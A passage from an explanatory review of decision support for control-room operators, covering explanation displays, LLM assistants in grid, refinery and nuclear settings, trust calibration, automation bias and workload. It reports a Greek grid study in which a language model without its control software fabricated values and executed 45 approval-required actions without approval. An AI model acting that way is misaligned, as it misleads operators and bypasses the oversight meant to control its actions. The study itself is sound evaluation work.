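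An experiment in another European project, ARTIMATION, had a similar result. It compared a proposed solution without explanation, a version with red and green areas for bad and good alternatives, and a more detailed version with a timeline and a second option. Fennedy and colleagues report that controllers preferred the one without explanation. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) also finds that explanations are not always necessary, and suggests research on using them in education and training.

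Mallard, another Bluebird agent, has a separate display for each setting. It classifies each conflict, goes through a ranked list of standard solutions, and simulates the traffic to check that a solution doesn't cause a new conflict (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*).

In training, controllers could replay this process step by step, seeing the type of conflict, the solution Mallard chose and the change to each aircraft's plan. In live work, they would see only the proposed paths, the points where aircraft need instructions, the clearances ready for review, and any conflict alerts with suggested solutions. They could still open the detailed view if something looked wrong. Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet tested how well they work for controllers.

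The division assumes that a controller who has studied the agent in training will recognise when its reasoning needs checking. This is plausible for familiar conflicts, but in an unfamiliar one the controller may need the detailed view most and have the least time to read it.

### When an explanation only persuades

A rise in the acceptance rate does not show whether explanations help operators recognise good advice or make all advice more convincing. The table shows invented results for 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong.

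| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 85% | 85% |
| Explanation that persuades | 88 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 97% | 89% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90% | 96% |

The persuasive explanation increases the share of correct decisions, even though operators now accept nearly all the wrong advice. If wrong advice is rare but dangerous, the explanation could do more harm than good. Researchers could detect this in some of the experiments on judging proposals because they counted correct rejections separately.

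In one study in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, airline pilots checked recommended diversions to other airports less when the system was more transparent. They may have needed fewer checks because the important information was already in front of them, or they may have assumed the plan was sound because the system gave reasons for it.

The method of producing an explanation can also mislead people. Some programs explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one to its behaviour. Zou and Borst cite researchers who warn that the simpler model may not reflect how the original reached its result and, for high-stakes work, recommend models that people can inspect directly. ARTIMATION tried three programs that explain a model's output, with coloured bars showing which factors raised or lowered a predicted take-off delay. Controllers criticised all three because the factors had little relevance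 to their work.

An explanation is more likely to expose errors if operators can compare it with something they know independently. Hawk's display made this possible by showing controllers the 12-knot difference in speed, which they knew hardly mattered. In the formaldehyde plant, a message that the pressure control has probably failed, with 90% confidence, gives the operator little to compare. An operator who is told that the diagnosis rests on a low nitrogen flow reading has a reason to look at the tank pressure. If the pump is running and the pressure is steady, the flow meter may be at fault.

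## Assistants that answer in ordinary language

An operator who suspects a faulty flow meter has to find the other readings, open the right procedure and perhaps phone a more experienced colleague. Some newer assistants let the operator type a question instead. They use a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. It can give a fluent answer to almost any question, but the answer may be wrong.

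Using these assistants in control rooms is a recent idea. *eGridGPT*, a 2024 report from NLR, a US energy laboratory, describes itself as the first research on using language models in power grid control rooms.

### From question to answer

Suppose the pressure in the formaldehyde plant's methanol tank is falling, and the operator asks why and what to do. A typical assistant would work as follows:

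1. It collects the latest readings from the control system.
2. It searches the plant's procedures and records of past events for passages that match the question in meaning, even if the wording differs.
3. It passes the question, the readings and the passages to the language model.
4. The model writes an answer, ideally with a reference to the procedure. In some designs it can first run other software, such as a simulator.

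Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It lets staff change a procedure without retraining the model. But errors can enter at each step.

| Error | How it could affect the answer |
|---|---|
| Stale data | The assistant uses a normal pressure reading from five minutes ago, and the pressure has since fallen by 3,300 pascals |
| Wrong document | The search returns the procedure for a failed pressure control, but the main nitrogen supply has failed |
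| Invented step | The model adds "open the bypass valve" because many procedures include it, but this tank has no bypass valve |
| Hidden doubt | The answer states that the pressure control has failed, although a supply failure fits the readings equally well |

All four answers could read equally well, so the operator can't detect the error from the style.

The search can also go wrong because control rooms have their own vocabulary. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a page from a company that sells software to grid operators, gives the example "Which outages impact COI?" A general-purpose chatbot might take COI to mean a certificate of insurance, but grid operators in the western United States use it to mean the California-Oregon Intertie, a set of power lines.

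MISO, which operates the grid across 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, has developed an assistant that answers questions about its operating procedures. New operators take a long time to learn these, and experienced ones take their knowledge with them when they leave. Parran's *Building Trust in LLMs* lists five measures that MISO uses to test the answers, but gives no scores. Correctness is whether the answer's facts are true, and faithfulness is whether the cited passages support it. An answer that accurately repeats an outdated procedure is faithful but incorrect. Two more measures assess the search by how many of the retrieved passages are useful and how many of the necessary facts they contain. If an answer needs four facts and the search finds three, the model can only leave out the fourth or make it up. The fifth measure is whether the answer addresses the question.

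Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States combine a language model with a separate tool that diagnoses faults from plant data and physical models, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. The language model helps to present the diagnosis clearly. Because the separate tool makes the diagnosis, the language model is less likely to invent one, but it could still word an uncertain diagnosis too confidently.

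### Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant

Honeywell launched its Experion Operations Assistant commercially in March 2026, after pilots with the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. Honeywell (2025) had announced a pilot at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas the previous November. The assistant works within Honeywell's distributed control system, where it combines past records with live data. According to the launch announcement (Honeywell, 2026), language models analyse this information in real time to advise operators of impending problems, so operators receive warnings without having to ask.

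An earlier announcement, Digital Refining's *Honeywell and Chevron collaborate on AI-assisted solutions for refining processes*, describes a plan to draw the advice from past records by searching them for patterns of alarms and the operator actions that brought the process back to normal. This could preserve the knowledge of staff who are about to retire. But a process sometimes recovers by itself, and whatever the operator did just before would then look like the cause in the records.

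Honeywell claims that during the pilots, the assistant predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes before they would have happened. That would be a useful margin in the methanol tank, where the pressure takes about eight minutes to reach its critical limit. Trade coverage such as Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) repeats the vendor's figure without further data.

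Honeywell's announcement omits the false-alarm rate and the number of alarms that arrived without a warning. Suppose the assistant gave 50 warnings in a week, and 10 of them came seven minutes before a real alarm. Honeywell could truthfully report an average of seven minutes' warning, although the other 40 warnings were false.

It is also unclear how Honeywell counted alarms that operators prevented, since these look like false alarms in the records. Finally, Honeywell gives no comparison of operators with and without the assistant. It says that the warnings let operators take corrective action, but not how often they did so, whether the action was right, or whether the plants had less downtime as a result.

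### Tests of the model alone

Researchers have published more detail about experimental assistants, but mostly from tests without operators. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested an assistant for the Greek power grid. It works with a digital twin, a computer model of the grid that uses real measurements. The language model chooses which analysis to run and for what date and time. Separate control software checks the request, runs the analysis and inserts the resulting numbers into the answer with their units and times, so the language model never supplies a number itself.

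The researchers wrote 118 tasks, such as retrieving a forecast or simulating the load on the lines at a certain hour. Some tasks had missing data, and others contained deliberate attempts to mislead the model. The researchers ran each task five times, and the assistant succeeded in 93.7% of the 590 runs.

The most worrying failures occurred in ordinary work. In 11 of 310 such runs, the model asked for the wrong information:

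- In five it chose the wrong data, for example the solar forecast instead of the wind forecast.
- In three it simulated the wrong hour, and in two it retrieved the wrong day.
- In one it retrieved the wrong number of notifications.

Every number in these answers was genuine, but it was the answer to a different question from the one asked. At this rate, an operator who asked 30 questions in a shift would get about one such answer.

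The researchers also ran the model without the control software. It then made up values in all 30 runs with missing data and carried out all 45 actions that required approval without waiting for it. Only 107 of its 273 answers had numbers that the data fully supported. Running without the software removed many protections at once. When the researchers switched off only the two that handle numbers, unsupported figures appeared in 9 of 132 answers.

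Language models usually include some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. In the Greek test, turning up the randomness reduced the share of correctly chosen analyses from 96.8% to 91.9%. The test used four fairly small models that could run on the researchers' own hardware, and larger commercial models might make fewer mistakes.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests a longer task, in which a model has to find combinations of failures that would overload a grid. A grid with 200 lines has 19,900 possible pairs of line failures, and the model can run only a limited number of checks. The benchmark therefore records whether the model stops too early and whether its checks support its conclusions. A report that the model found no dangerous combinations sounds equally reassuring whether it ran 10 checks or 10,000.

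The nuclear studies have also mostly tested what a model can do by itself. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), researchers connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to live readings from a test loop for a small reactor. From 31 simultaneous measurements, it correctly attributed the zero power to a fully inserted control rod rather than a fault. It also flagged impossible readings such as negative flow rates. The researchers conclude that such a model can improve operators' decisions, but correct answers to selected problems don't show how often it would be wrong or what operators would do with its advice.

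In *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, Lee, Cha and colleagues asked a model to deal with an abnormal concentration of boron, which helps control the reactor by absorbing neutrons, and to write a new procedure in the style of an existing manual. They report that the model could carry out commands and adjust the reactor's settings. The new procedure calls for especially careful checking, because a model can write one that is plausible but wrong.

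*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) compares ways of preparing models for the US licensing exam that human reactor operators take, including further training and document retrieval. An exam can test whether a model knows how a reactor works, but its questions supply the relevant facts, which an assistant in a control room has to find among thousands of changing readings.

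### Tests with people

There is little evidence on how control-room operators perform with these assistants. In the closest comparison, from factory management, 134 decision-makers used either a chat assistant or a conventional dashboard. The assistant reduced perceived workload and made simpler tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither tool led to consistently more accurate decisions. The participants were managers interpreting production data, so the study is weak evidence of how an operator would perform with an assistant during a process upset.

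Mylonas and colleagues plan to test their assistant in a simulated control room by comparing people's work with and without it. They intend to measure speed, errors, trust, and whether operators notice when an answer uses the wrong source. The last measure would be particularly useful because the control software let these errors through.

Some designers use a simulated operator instead. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure assistant for nuclear control rooms that includes a computer model of human thinking. The model predicts how long an operator will need for a series of steps and where the operator might get confused. It could help designers find awkward steps, but it can't show how real operators would react to a convincing wrong answer.

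### The guidance from CISA and its partners

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies warn that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can give operators plausible but false information.

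The warning concerns decisions, so it doesn't rule out an assistant that only advises, but the second reason applies to advice too. If an assistant wrongly reports that the nitrogen supply is working, the operator may formally make the safety decision but base it entirely on an invented fact.

CISA and its partners observe that organisations typically use language models on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant, while models that make numerical predictions work closer to the equipment. Honeywell's assistant puts language models on the control system's own network. The CISA guidance doesn't forbid this, but a plant that does it has less experience from other organisations to learn from.

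The agencies also recommend keeping people involved in critical actions and training them to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. They advise owners to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. A buyer of Honeywell's assistant would need the missing false-alarm rate to make that comparison.

### What the safeguards miss

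Developers combine several protections, and each leaves some errors untouched.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the procedure | Invented steps, if the operator checks the source | An outdated or unsuitable procedure, or a missing step |
| Read-only access | Direct changes to the equipment by the model | Bad advice that the operator carries out |
| Inserting numbers from the data | Made-up values | A genuine value for the wrong hour or place |
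| Requiring approval | Actions that nobody has authorised | A wrong action that the operator approves |
| Testing the proposal in a simulator | Plans that break known physical limits | Wrong starting data, or effects that the simulator leaves out |

A citation helps only if the operator opens it, and reading the cited procedure may take as long as finding it unaided. Xiao and colleagues try to prevent the assistant from inventing steps in the first place. Their assistant converts the written procedures into a map of permitted steps and the controls each one uses, then bases its suggestions on that map, so it should not suggest steps that are missing from the procedures. It could still suggest steps meant for a different fault.

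To limit access, CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant's network sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back in. This also makes it harder for an attacker to reach the plant through the assistant. Each transfer may add a delay, so plants with this design need to show how old each reading is.

Approval has a different weakness because it relies on the operator to notice when a proposal is incomplete. In 3 of 60 runs in the Greek test, the assistant proposed an action for only one of the two lines named in the request. The control software correctly held the proposal for approval but could not detect that the other line was missing.

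Simulation is the strongest check on a proposed action because it doesn't depend on how convincing the text is. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026), a language model generates plans for which lines to disconnect when a utility shuts off power to reduce wildfire risk. Existing grid-analysis software can then test each plan. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) presents an interface through which language models can set up and run studies in the French grid operator RTE's simulator under human supervision.

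If the language model also sets up the simulation, however, its mistakes can make the check misleading. Suppose a plan would load a line to 95% of its limit at 13:00 and 104% at 14:00. The operator asks about 14:00, but the model runs the simulation for 13:00 and reports that the plan is safe. The calculation is correct for 13:00, so the only sign of the error is the time printed beside the result, which is easy to overlook when the operator was hoping for that answer.

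## Why operators accept or reject advice

Trust partly determines whether an operator checks a recommendation or acts on it at once. Operators follow a system's mistakes when they trust it too much and reject its good advice when they trust it too little. Trust is therefore most useful when it matches the quality of the advice.

### How trust forms and changes

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See apply research on trust between people to trust in machines, and treat trust as partly a feeling. A train dispatcher who can verify a recommendation at a glance hardly needs trust, but one who has no time to check it or can't fully understand how the software works has to decide how far to trust it.

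Operators draw on three kinds of information:

- Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. The dispatcher may have seen its advice on train order work 40 times.
- Process is how the system works. The dispatcher may know that it compares the delays of every train in the area over the next 20 minutes.
- Purpose is what the developers built the system to do. The dispatcher may know that they designed it for ordinary delays and not for major track closures.

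Trust that depends on only one kind of information about a system is fragile. For example, a dispatcher who knows only the system's track record can't tell whether a failure was a rare exception or a sign of more to come. A new system has no track record, so operators go by its stated purpose, their training and what colleagues say about it.

Trust also lags behind performance. A simple model of the lag is

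new trust = old trust + k × (trust that current performance deserves − old trust),

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the operator adjusts. Suppose trust is 80 out of 100, k is 0.2, and a software fault lowers the deserved level to 40. Trust falls to 72 after the next recommendation and is still about 53 after five. The operator trusts the system too much during this time, and will trust it too little for a while after engineers repair it. Lee and See report that an equation of this type explained 60–86% of the variation in how operators relied on automatic controllers in a simulated process plant.

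The equation assumes that operators keep seeing how the system performs. If they stop using it, they may never find out that it has improved. This is a particular problem with software that acts directly on the plant, because an operator who switches to manual control can no longer watch the software work. An operator who ignores a recommendation on the screen can still compare it with what happens next.

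Trust also depends on the kind of failure. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one, which operators could learn to work around. A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar, independent controllers. Operators also tend to work manually when their confidence in themselves exceeds their trust in the system, so two operators who trust a system equally may use it differently.

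### Why more trust is not always better

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They use "resolution" to mean how much trust varies with the system's capability. When resolution is poor, an operator's trust may be right on average but doesn't help them decide which recommendations to check.

A simple model shows how this affects decisions. The advice is right with probability r. The operator accepts right advice with probability a, rejects wrong advice with probability b, and makes the right decision with probability h after rejecting advice. The share of right decisions by the operator and the system together is

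joint accuracy = ra + [r(1 − a) + (1 − r)b]h.

The first term covers right advice that the operator accepts. The bracket is the share of all advice, right or wrong, that the operator rejects, and h is the chance that the operator makes a good decision after rejecting advice. The table compares six operators. They all use a system that is right 90% of the time (r = 0.9), and they all make a good decision 80% of the time after rejecting its advice (h = 0.8).

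| Operator | Right advice accepted (a) | Wrong advice rejected (b) | Acceptance rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Very trusting | 99% | 10% | 98.1% | 90.6% |
| Catches few errors | 95% | 10% | 94.5% | 89.9% |
| Catches some errors | 95% | 40% | 91.5% | 92.3% |
| Catches most errors | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | 95.5% |
| Sceptical | 70% | 80% | 65.0% | 91.0% |

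The operator who catches only 10% of the system's errors does slightly worse than the system alone. An operator who catches 40% raises joint accuracy to 92.3%, higher than either the system or the operator would achieve alone. If this second operator then became very trusting, the acceptance rate would rise by more than six percentage points, but joint accuracy would fall to 90.6%.

The operator improves on the system only when

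(1 − r)bh > r(1 − a)(1 − h).

The left side is the gain from replacing wrong advice with a correct decision, and the right side is the loss from replacing correct advice with a wrong decision. In this example, an operator who accepts 95% of the correct advice has to reject at least 11.25% of the wrong advice to match the system.

In this model, accepting wrong advice always leads to a wrong decision, all mistakes are equally serious, and checking takes no time. The value of h is also the same after right and wrong advice, although the cases the system gets wrong may be harder for the operator too. Yes-or-no questions need a different formula, because an operator who rejects the system's answer must choose the other one, which is correct exactly when the system is wrong. Joint accuracy is then ra + (1 − r)b, and the same operator would have to reject 45% of the wrong advice to match the system's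 accuracy.

### Following advice too readily

Automation bias can mean missing a problem that the system doesn't report. In 1995, the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew didn't notice the ship drifting off course for at least a day before it ran aground.

Simulator experiments suggest that such misses are more likely when operators have other work to do. People noticed almost all of the automation's failures when watching it was their only task, but far fewer when they had other tasks and the automation had been consistently reliable. Lee and See report that researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with experienced pilots, and again with rare faults, so neither inexperience nor an unrealistic number of failures is a likely explanation.

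It is hard to predict which operators will miss an automated system's failures. In one experiment, when the system's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers noticed 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. An employer who used such a questionnaire to screen out operators with high scores might reject those who notice more failures.

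An operator can miss a wrong recommendation without having trusted the system too much. Suppose it takes two minutes to check a recommendation, and one in 100 is wrong. The operator would have to spend an average of 200 minutes checking to find one error, and may have more useful things to do. Skipping the checks is reasonable if a typical error causes a short train delay, but not if an error could cause a collision.

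Experienced operators may also accept advice they disagree with. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) describes a study in which five experienced Swedish air traffic controllers were given 20 recommendations for resolving a conflict between two aircraft. The controllers accepted 19 of them. In a questionnaire, two participants said they had accepted some despite disagreeing, and one commented that there had been no reason to distrust the advice.

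The researchers had told the controllers that every recommendation would resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, so it was reasonable to accept them. None of the recommendations was unsafe, so the study did not test whether controllers would follow dangerous advice. The formaldehyde experiments did not test this either. The evidence that people overlook failures in simulators is much stronger than the evidence that working control-room staff carry out dangerous recommendations.

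### When controllers reject their own solutions

Operators can also dismiss good advice. Zou and colleagues write that few of the many tools developed for air traffic controllers have reached live operations, because controllers have been reluctant to accept them. One possible reason is that software and controllers solve problems differently. Strategic conformance is how closely a system's solutions and reasoning match an operator's own.

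Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested whether 16 professional air traffic controllers would accept advice more readily when it matched their own solutions. The researchers recorded how each controller resolved conflicts between aircraft, then disguised the traffic and presented some of that controller's own solutions as advice from a machine. Controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. But they still rejected it in 25% of cases, without knowing that the solutions were their own.

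In the 2015 experiment, the researchers looked for the reason by testing nine trainees as well as the five experienced controllers. All 14 first resolved the same conflict four times, mixed in with other traffic so that they wouldn't recognise it. Two weeks later, they worked through it again with advice. The researchers considered three explanations.

The controllers might not always solve a conflict in the same way. Westin and colleagues found that the controllers' consistency depended on how it was defined. Seven participants always turned an aircraft behind the other one, four always turned it in front, and three did so twice each way. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A replay could therefore match a controller's general approach and still differ from what that controller would choose on another day.

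Operators might also reject advice because they are prejudiced against machines. To test this, the researchers told the experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted nearly all of it, so their decisions showed no difference between the two sources. They did rate the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own solutions, but only four people gave ratings.

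Finally, the display might have hidden the reasons for the advice. The trainees used two versions of the solution-space diagram, one of which showed more about the surrounding aircraft. They found this version easier to understand but did not accept advice more often when using it.

Variation in the controllers' own choices is the most plausible of the three explanations, but the experiment was too small to show which is correct. It also gave only weak support to the original finding, because trainees accepted 14 of 18 matching recommendations and 12 of 18 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016) also reports a non-significant difference among nine trainees, but they appear to be the same people, so this is probably not a separate confirmation.

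### Personal, group and optimised advice

The later MAHALO project used machine learning to produce the advice. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues describe it in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (2023) as two years of technical work on how AI affects controllers' performance. Westin, Borst and colleagues report its main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022). The experiment involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and produced usable data from 32 of them.

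Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts without help. Some weeks later, they received three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own habits, group advice followed those of the participants as a whole, and optimised advice was designed for safe separation with little deviation from the planned route, regardless of habits.

The researchers couldn't train reliable personal models, because they had only six solutions from each controller for each conflict, and most controllers varied their choices. They instead based the personal advice on patterns in each controller's solutions. The results differed between the two countries and the two traffic scenarios.

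| Scenario | Which advice controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised more than personal or group |
| Italy, B | No overall difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised more than group |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group more than optimised |

One likely reason is that the optimised advice differed by country. It aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, although the required minimum is 5. When the researchers grouped controllers by how much space they usually left between aircraft, those whose habits were closer to the optimised advice generally responded to it more favourably. Controllers who preferred a different distance tended to respond less favourably when the display gave more detail about the advice, perhaps because the detail made the mismatch clearer.

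Westin and colleagues' results support the claim that air traffic controllers care about the distance between aircraft and respond better to advice that matches their preference. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. In one of the four comparisons, controllers preferred the optimised advice to the version meant to match their own habits.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

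Emergency call dispatchers have to recognise a cardiac arrest from what a caller tells them, then explain how to start chest compressions. Copenhagen's emergency medical service used a machine-learning model that analysed calls and estimated the probability of an arrest every second. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the model's alerts helped dispatchers recognise arrests.

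The trial lasted 16 months. When the model detected a possible cardiac arrest, the software randomly either showed the alert on the dispatcher's main screen or hid it. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who followed it were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once. The researchers later used a national registry to identify the real arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
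|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests in the analysis | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests that dispatchers recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognise an arrest | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls in which dispatchers started compression instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was significant. Dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when alerts were hidden. If they had acted on the alerts at once, the 20-second average would have been close to zero.

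Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But 82% of the alerts shown to dispatchers were false, so they had good reason not to follow them automatically. Blomberg and colleagues write that they should have given dispatchers more training. With little training, dispatchers had to judge the model mainly by the alerts they saw.

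Even so, following every alert might have been worthwhile. The researchers estimate that it would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests, but would also have added 1,519 ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest recognised. The number of extra dispatches is fairly low because dispatchers had already sent the full cardiac-arrest response to nearly two-thirds of the calls with false alerts.

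The alerts may still have been useful. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers who couldn't see the alerts recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. By a simple calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in recognition of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

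Dispatchers also handled both calls with visible alerts and calls with hidden ones. If the alerts taught them to recognise arrests better, they would have improved on the calls with hidden alerts too, making the benefit look smaller. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that trials which randomise individual decisions can give biased results when people's behaviour changes with experience. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes.

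Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of seeing advice for the first time from the effect of getting used to it. Suppose alerts initially help dispatchers recognise four more cardiac arrests in every 100, but after months of false alarms dispatchers pay less attention and lose three of those four, leaving an overall gain of one. A trial that reports only this figure can't show whether the alerts never helped much or whether dispatchers stopped listening to them. Wang and Baiocchi propose distinguishing the two effects by starting and stopping the assistance at different times for different people, with some having it throughout and others never.

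### Helping operators tell good advice from bad

Trainers could include faulty recommendations in simulator exercises. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong and an operator receives ten per shift, the operator will see a wrong one about every 20 shifts, but a trainer can present ten wrong ones in an afternoon. Neither the air traffic experiments nor the Copenhagen trial tested this kind of training, but Lee and See report that people continue to use faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. This suggests that trainers should teach operators which conditions make the system fail, such as a stuck flow meter, as well as how often it fails.

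Training with too many examples of bad advice could make operators suspicious of all advice. In the model with r = 0.9 and h = 0.8, if training reduced the share of right advice that operators accept by 10 percentage points, they would have to catch an extra 22.5% of the wrong advice to compensate. If the system were right 99% of the time, even catching every error would not compensate, unless those errors were much more serious than the mistakes operators made after rejecting good advice.

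Operators could also decide before they see the recommendation. Suppose an operator answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the operator and the system would agree 74 times, and 72 of those answers would be right. The 26 disagreements would include eight of the system's ten errors, so the operator would know which cases to recheck. But the system would be right in the other 18, so an operator who always kept the first answer would be right less often than the system.

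This takes extra time, so it suits next-day grid planning or occasional practice better than live air traffic control. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which participants who took over engine monitoring from the automation for ten minutes were much better at noticing its later failures. The participants were monitoring rather than judging recommendations, but the result suggests that a short period of unaided work can help people check automation.

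Feedback on outcomes would let operators check whether their trust in the system matches its record. In Copenhagen, the registry could show dispatchers which alerts they had been right to ignore. But the 318 analysed calls with visible alerts included only 22 missed arrests in 16 months, spread over the whole staff, so dispatchers would need to learn from one another's cases as well as their own.

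Feedback is harder to give in air traffic control or on a power grid because nobody knows what would have happened if the operator had chosen differently. Trainers could replay the situation in a simulator and try the rejected advice. They would need to review accepted advice too, because operators who see only the times they wrongly rejected advice may learn to accept everything.

### Fitting advice to the operator's style

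Fitting advice to each operator's preferences can make it easier to accept when several solutions are safe and operators prefer different ones. If one controller likes to turn an aircraft behind another and a colleague likes to turn it in front, the system may lose little by following each preference. Westin and colleagues note a drawback at shift changes, when a controller has to understand and continue a colleague's work, which is easier if solutions are standard.

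The more serious objection, which Westin and colleagues acknowledge, is that advice fitted to an operator may repeat that operator's errors. A system that perfectly imitates an operator who is right 80% of the time is also right only 80% of the time. The operator would tend to accept its mistakes because they seem sensible. Acceptance could approach 100% while joint accuracy stayed at 80%, compared with 92.3% for an operator who catches some errors in independent advice.

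Westin and colleagues suggest starting with closely fitted advice and gradually introducing better solutions as controllers come to trust the system, but they have not tested this. If nobody told the controllers about the change, the system might seem less predictable, which could damage their trust.

The MAHALO researchers suggest letting controllers adjust some settings while the system optimises the rest. The most obvious setting to let them adjust is the distance between aircraft. A controller might ask for 8 miles instead of 6, but the system would never allow less than the required 5. The system would still choose which aircraft to turn and in which direction, so it would not copy the controller's mistakes in those choices.

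## How advice changes the operator's workload

A decision support system removes some of the operator's work but adds the work of reading and checking its advice. Air traffic controllers, for example, responded faster to advice that matched their own solutions, but they still had to read it and check it against the traffic. Whether the operator's workload falls depends largely on how long the checking takes, which can differ between quiet and busy hours.

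### A break-even rule

A train dispatcher who receives a recommendation no longer has to find the affected trains, work out what is delaying them and plan a new order for them. Instead, the dispatcher has to read the recommendation, compare it with the track diagram and perhaps record a reason for refusing it.

Suppose that solving a case alone takes T minutes, checking the advice takes c minutes, and a share u of the advice is usable. If the operator solves the case alone whenever the advice is unusable, then

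average time with advice = c + (1 − u)T.

The average time is shorter than T only when the checking time, c, is less than uT. For example, if T is 5 minutes and u is 0.8, checking must take under 4 minutes. A one-minute check cuts the average time to 2 minutes, while a 4.5-minute check raises it to 5.5. If the operator also spends a minute explaining each refusal, the limit on checking time drops to 3.8 minutes.

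The rule assumes that operators recognise unusable advice, and that reading it doesn't slow them down afterwards. It also counts minutes rather than effort.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment in which checking the drones' work used up much of the effort they saved. Participants identified targets with the help of drones at four levels of autonomy. They reported less workload at the two higher levels, where they approved or vetoed the drones' choices, than at the two lower ones. Advice alone may not have reduced their workload at all. One participant explained, "I still have to manually check the picture so it still feels like manual".

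### Why averages mislead

Advice may help least when the operator is busiest. During a disturbance, several faults may combine in a way the developers didn't anticipate, so less of the advice is usable and each recommendation takes longer to check. The table shows an invented shift as an example.

| | Quiet period | Upset |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 | 4 |
| Time to solve a case alone | 5 min | 5 min |
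| Share of advice that is usable | 80% | 40% |
| Time to check the advice | 2 min | 3 min |
| Average time with advice | 3 min | 6 min |
| Effect over the period | Saves 40 min | Costs 4 min |

Over the whole shift, the advice saves an average of 1.5 minutes per case, but the operator loses four minutes during the upset, when time matters most. For a similar reason, the alarm standards set separate limits for normal running and upsets.

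When cases arrive together, time spent on one also leaves less for the others. In an experiment reported in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), participants had two minutes to classify a batch of objects as hostile or not, and software classified any leftovers at random. The results roughly matched a model in which each object took 12 seconds, so a participant could finish ten. With 20 objects, a participant who made no mistakes would get only about 15 correct answers, including about five from the random classifications. Advice that cut the time to 6 seconds per object would let the participant finish all 20, but if checking the advice raised the time to 15 seconds, the participant would finish only eight.

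In the formaldehyde plant, the tool made no significant difference to the overall workload score, and it helped least in the alarm flood.

### Too little to do

Good advice can leave the operator with too little to do. An operator who handles eight cases an hour at five minutes each is busy for 40 minutes. If advice cuts each case to two minutes, only 16 minutes of work remain, and the operator spends most of the hour watching.

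People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

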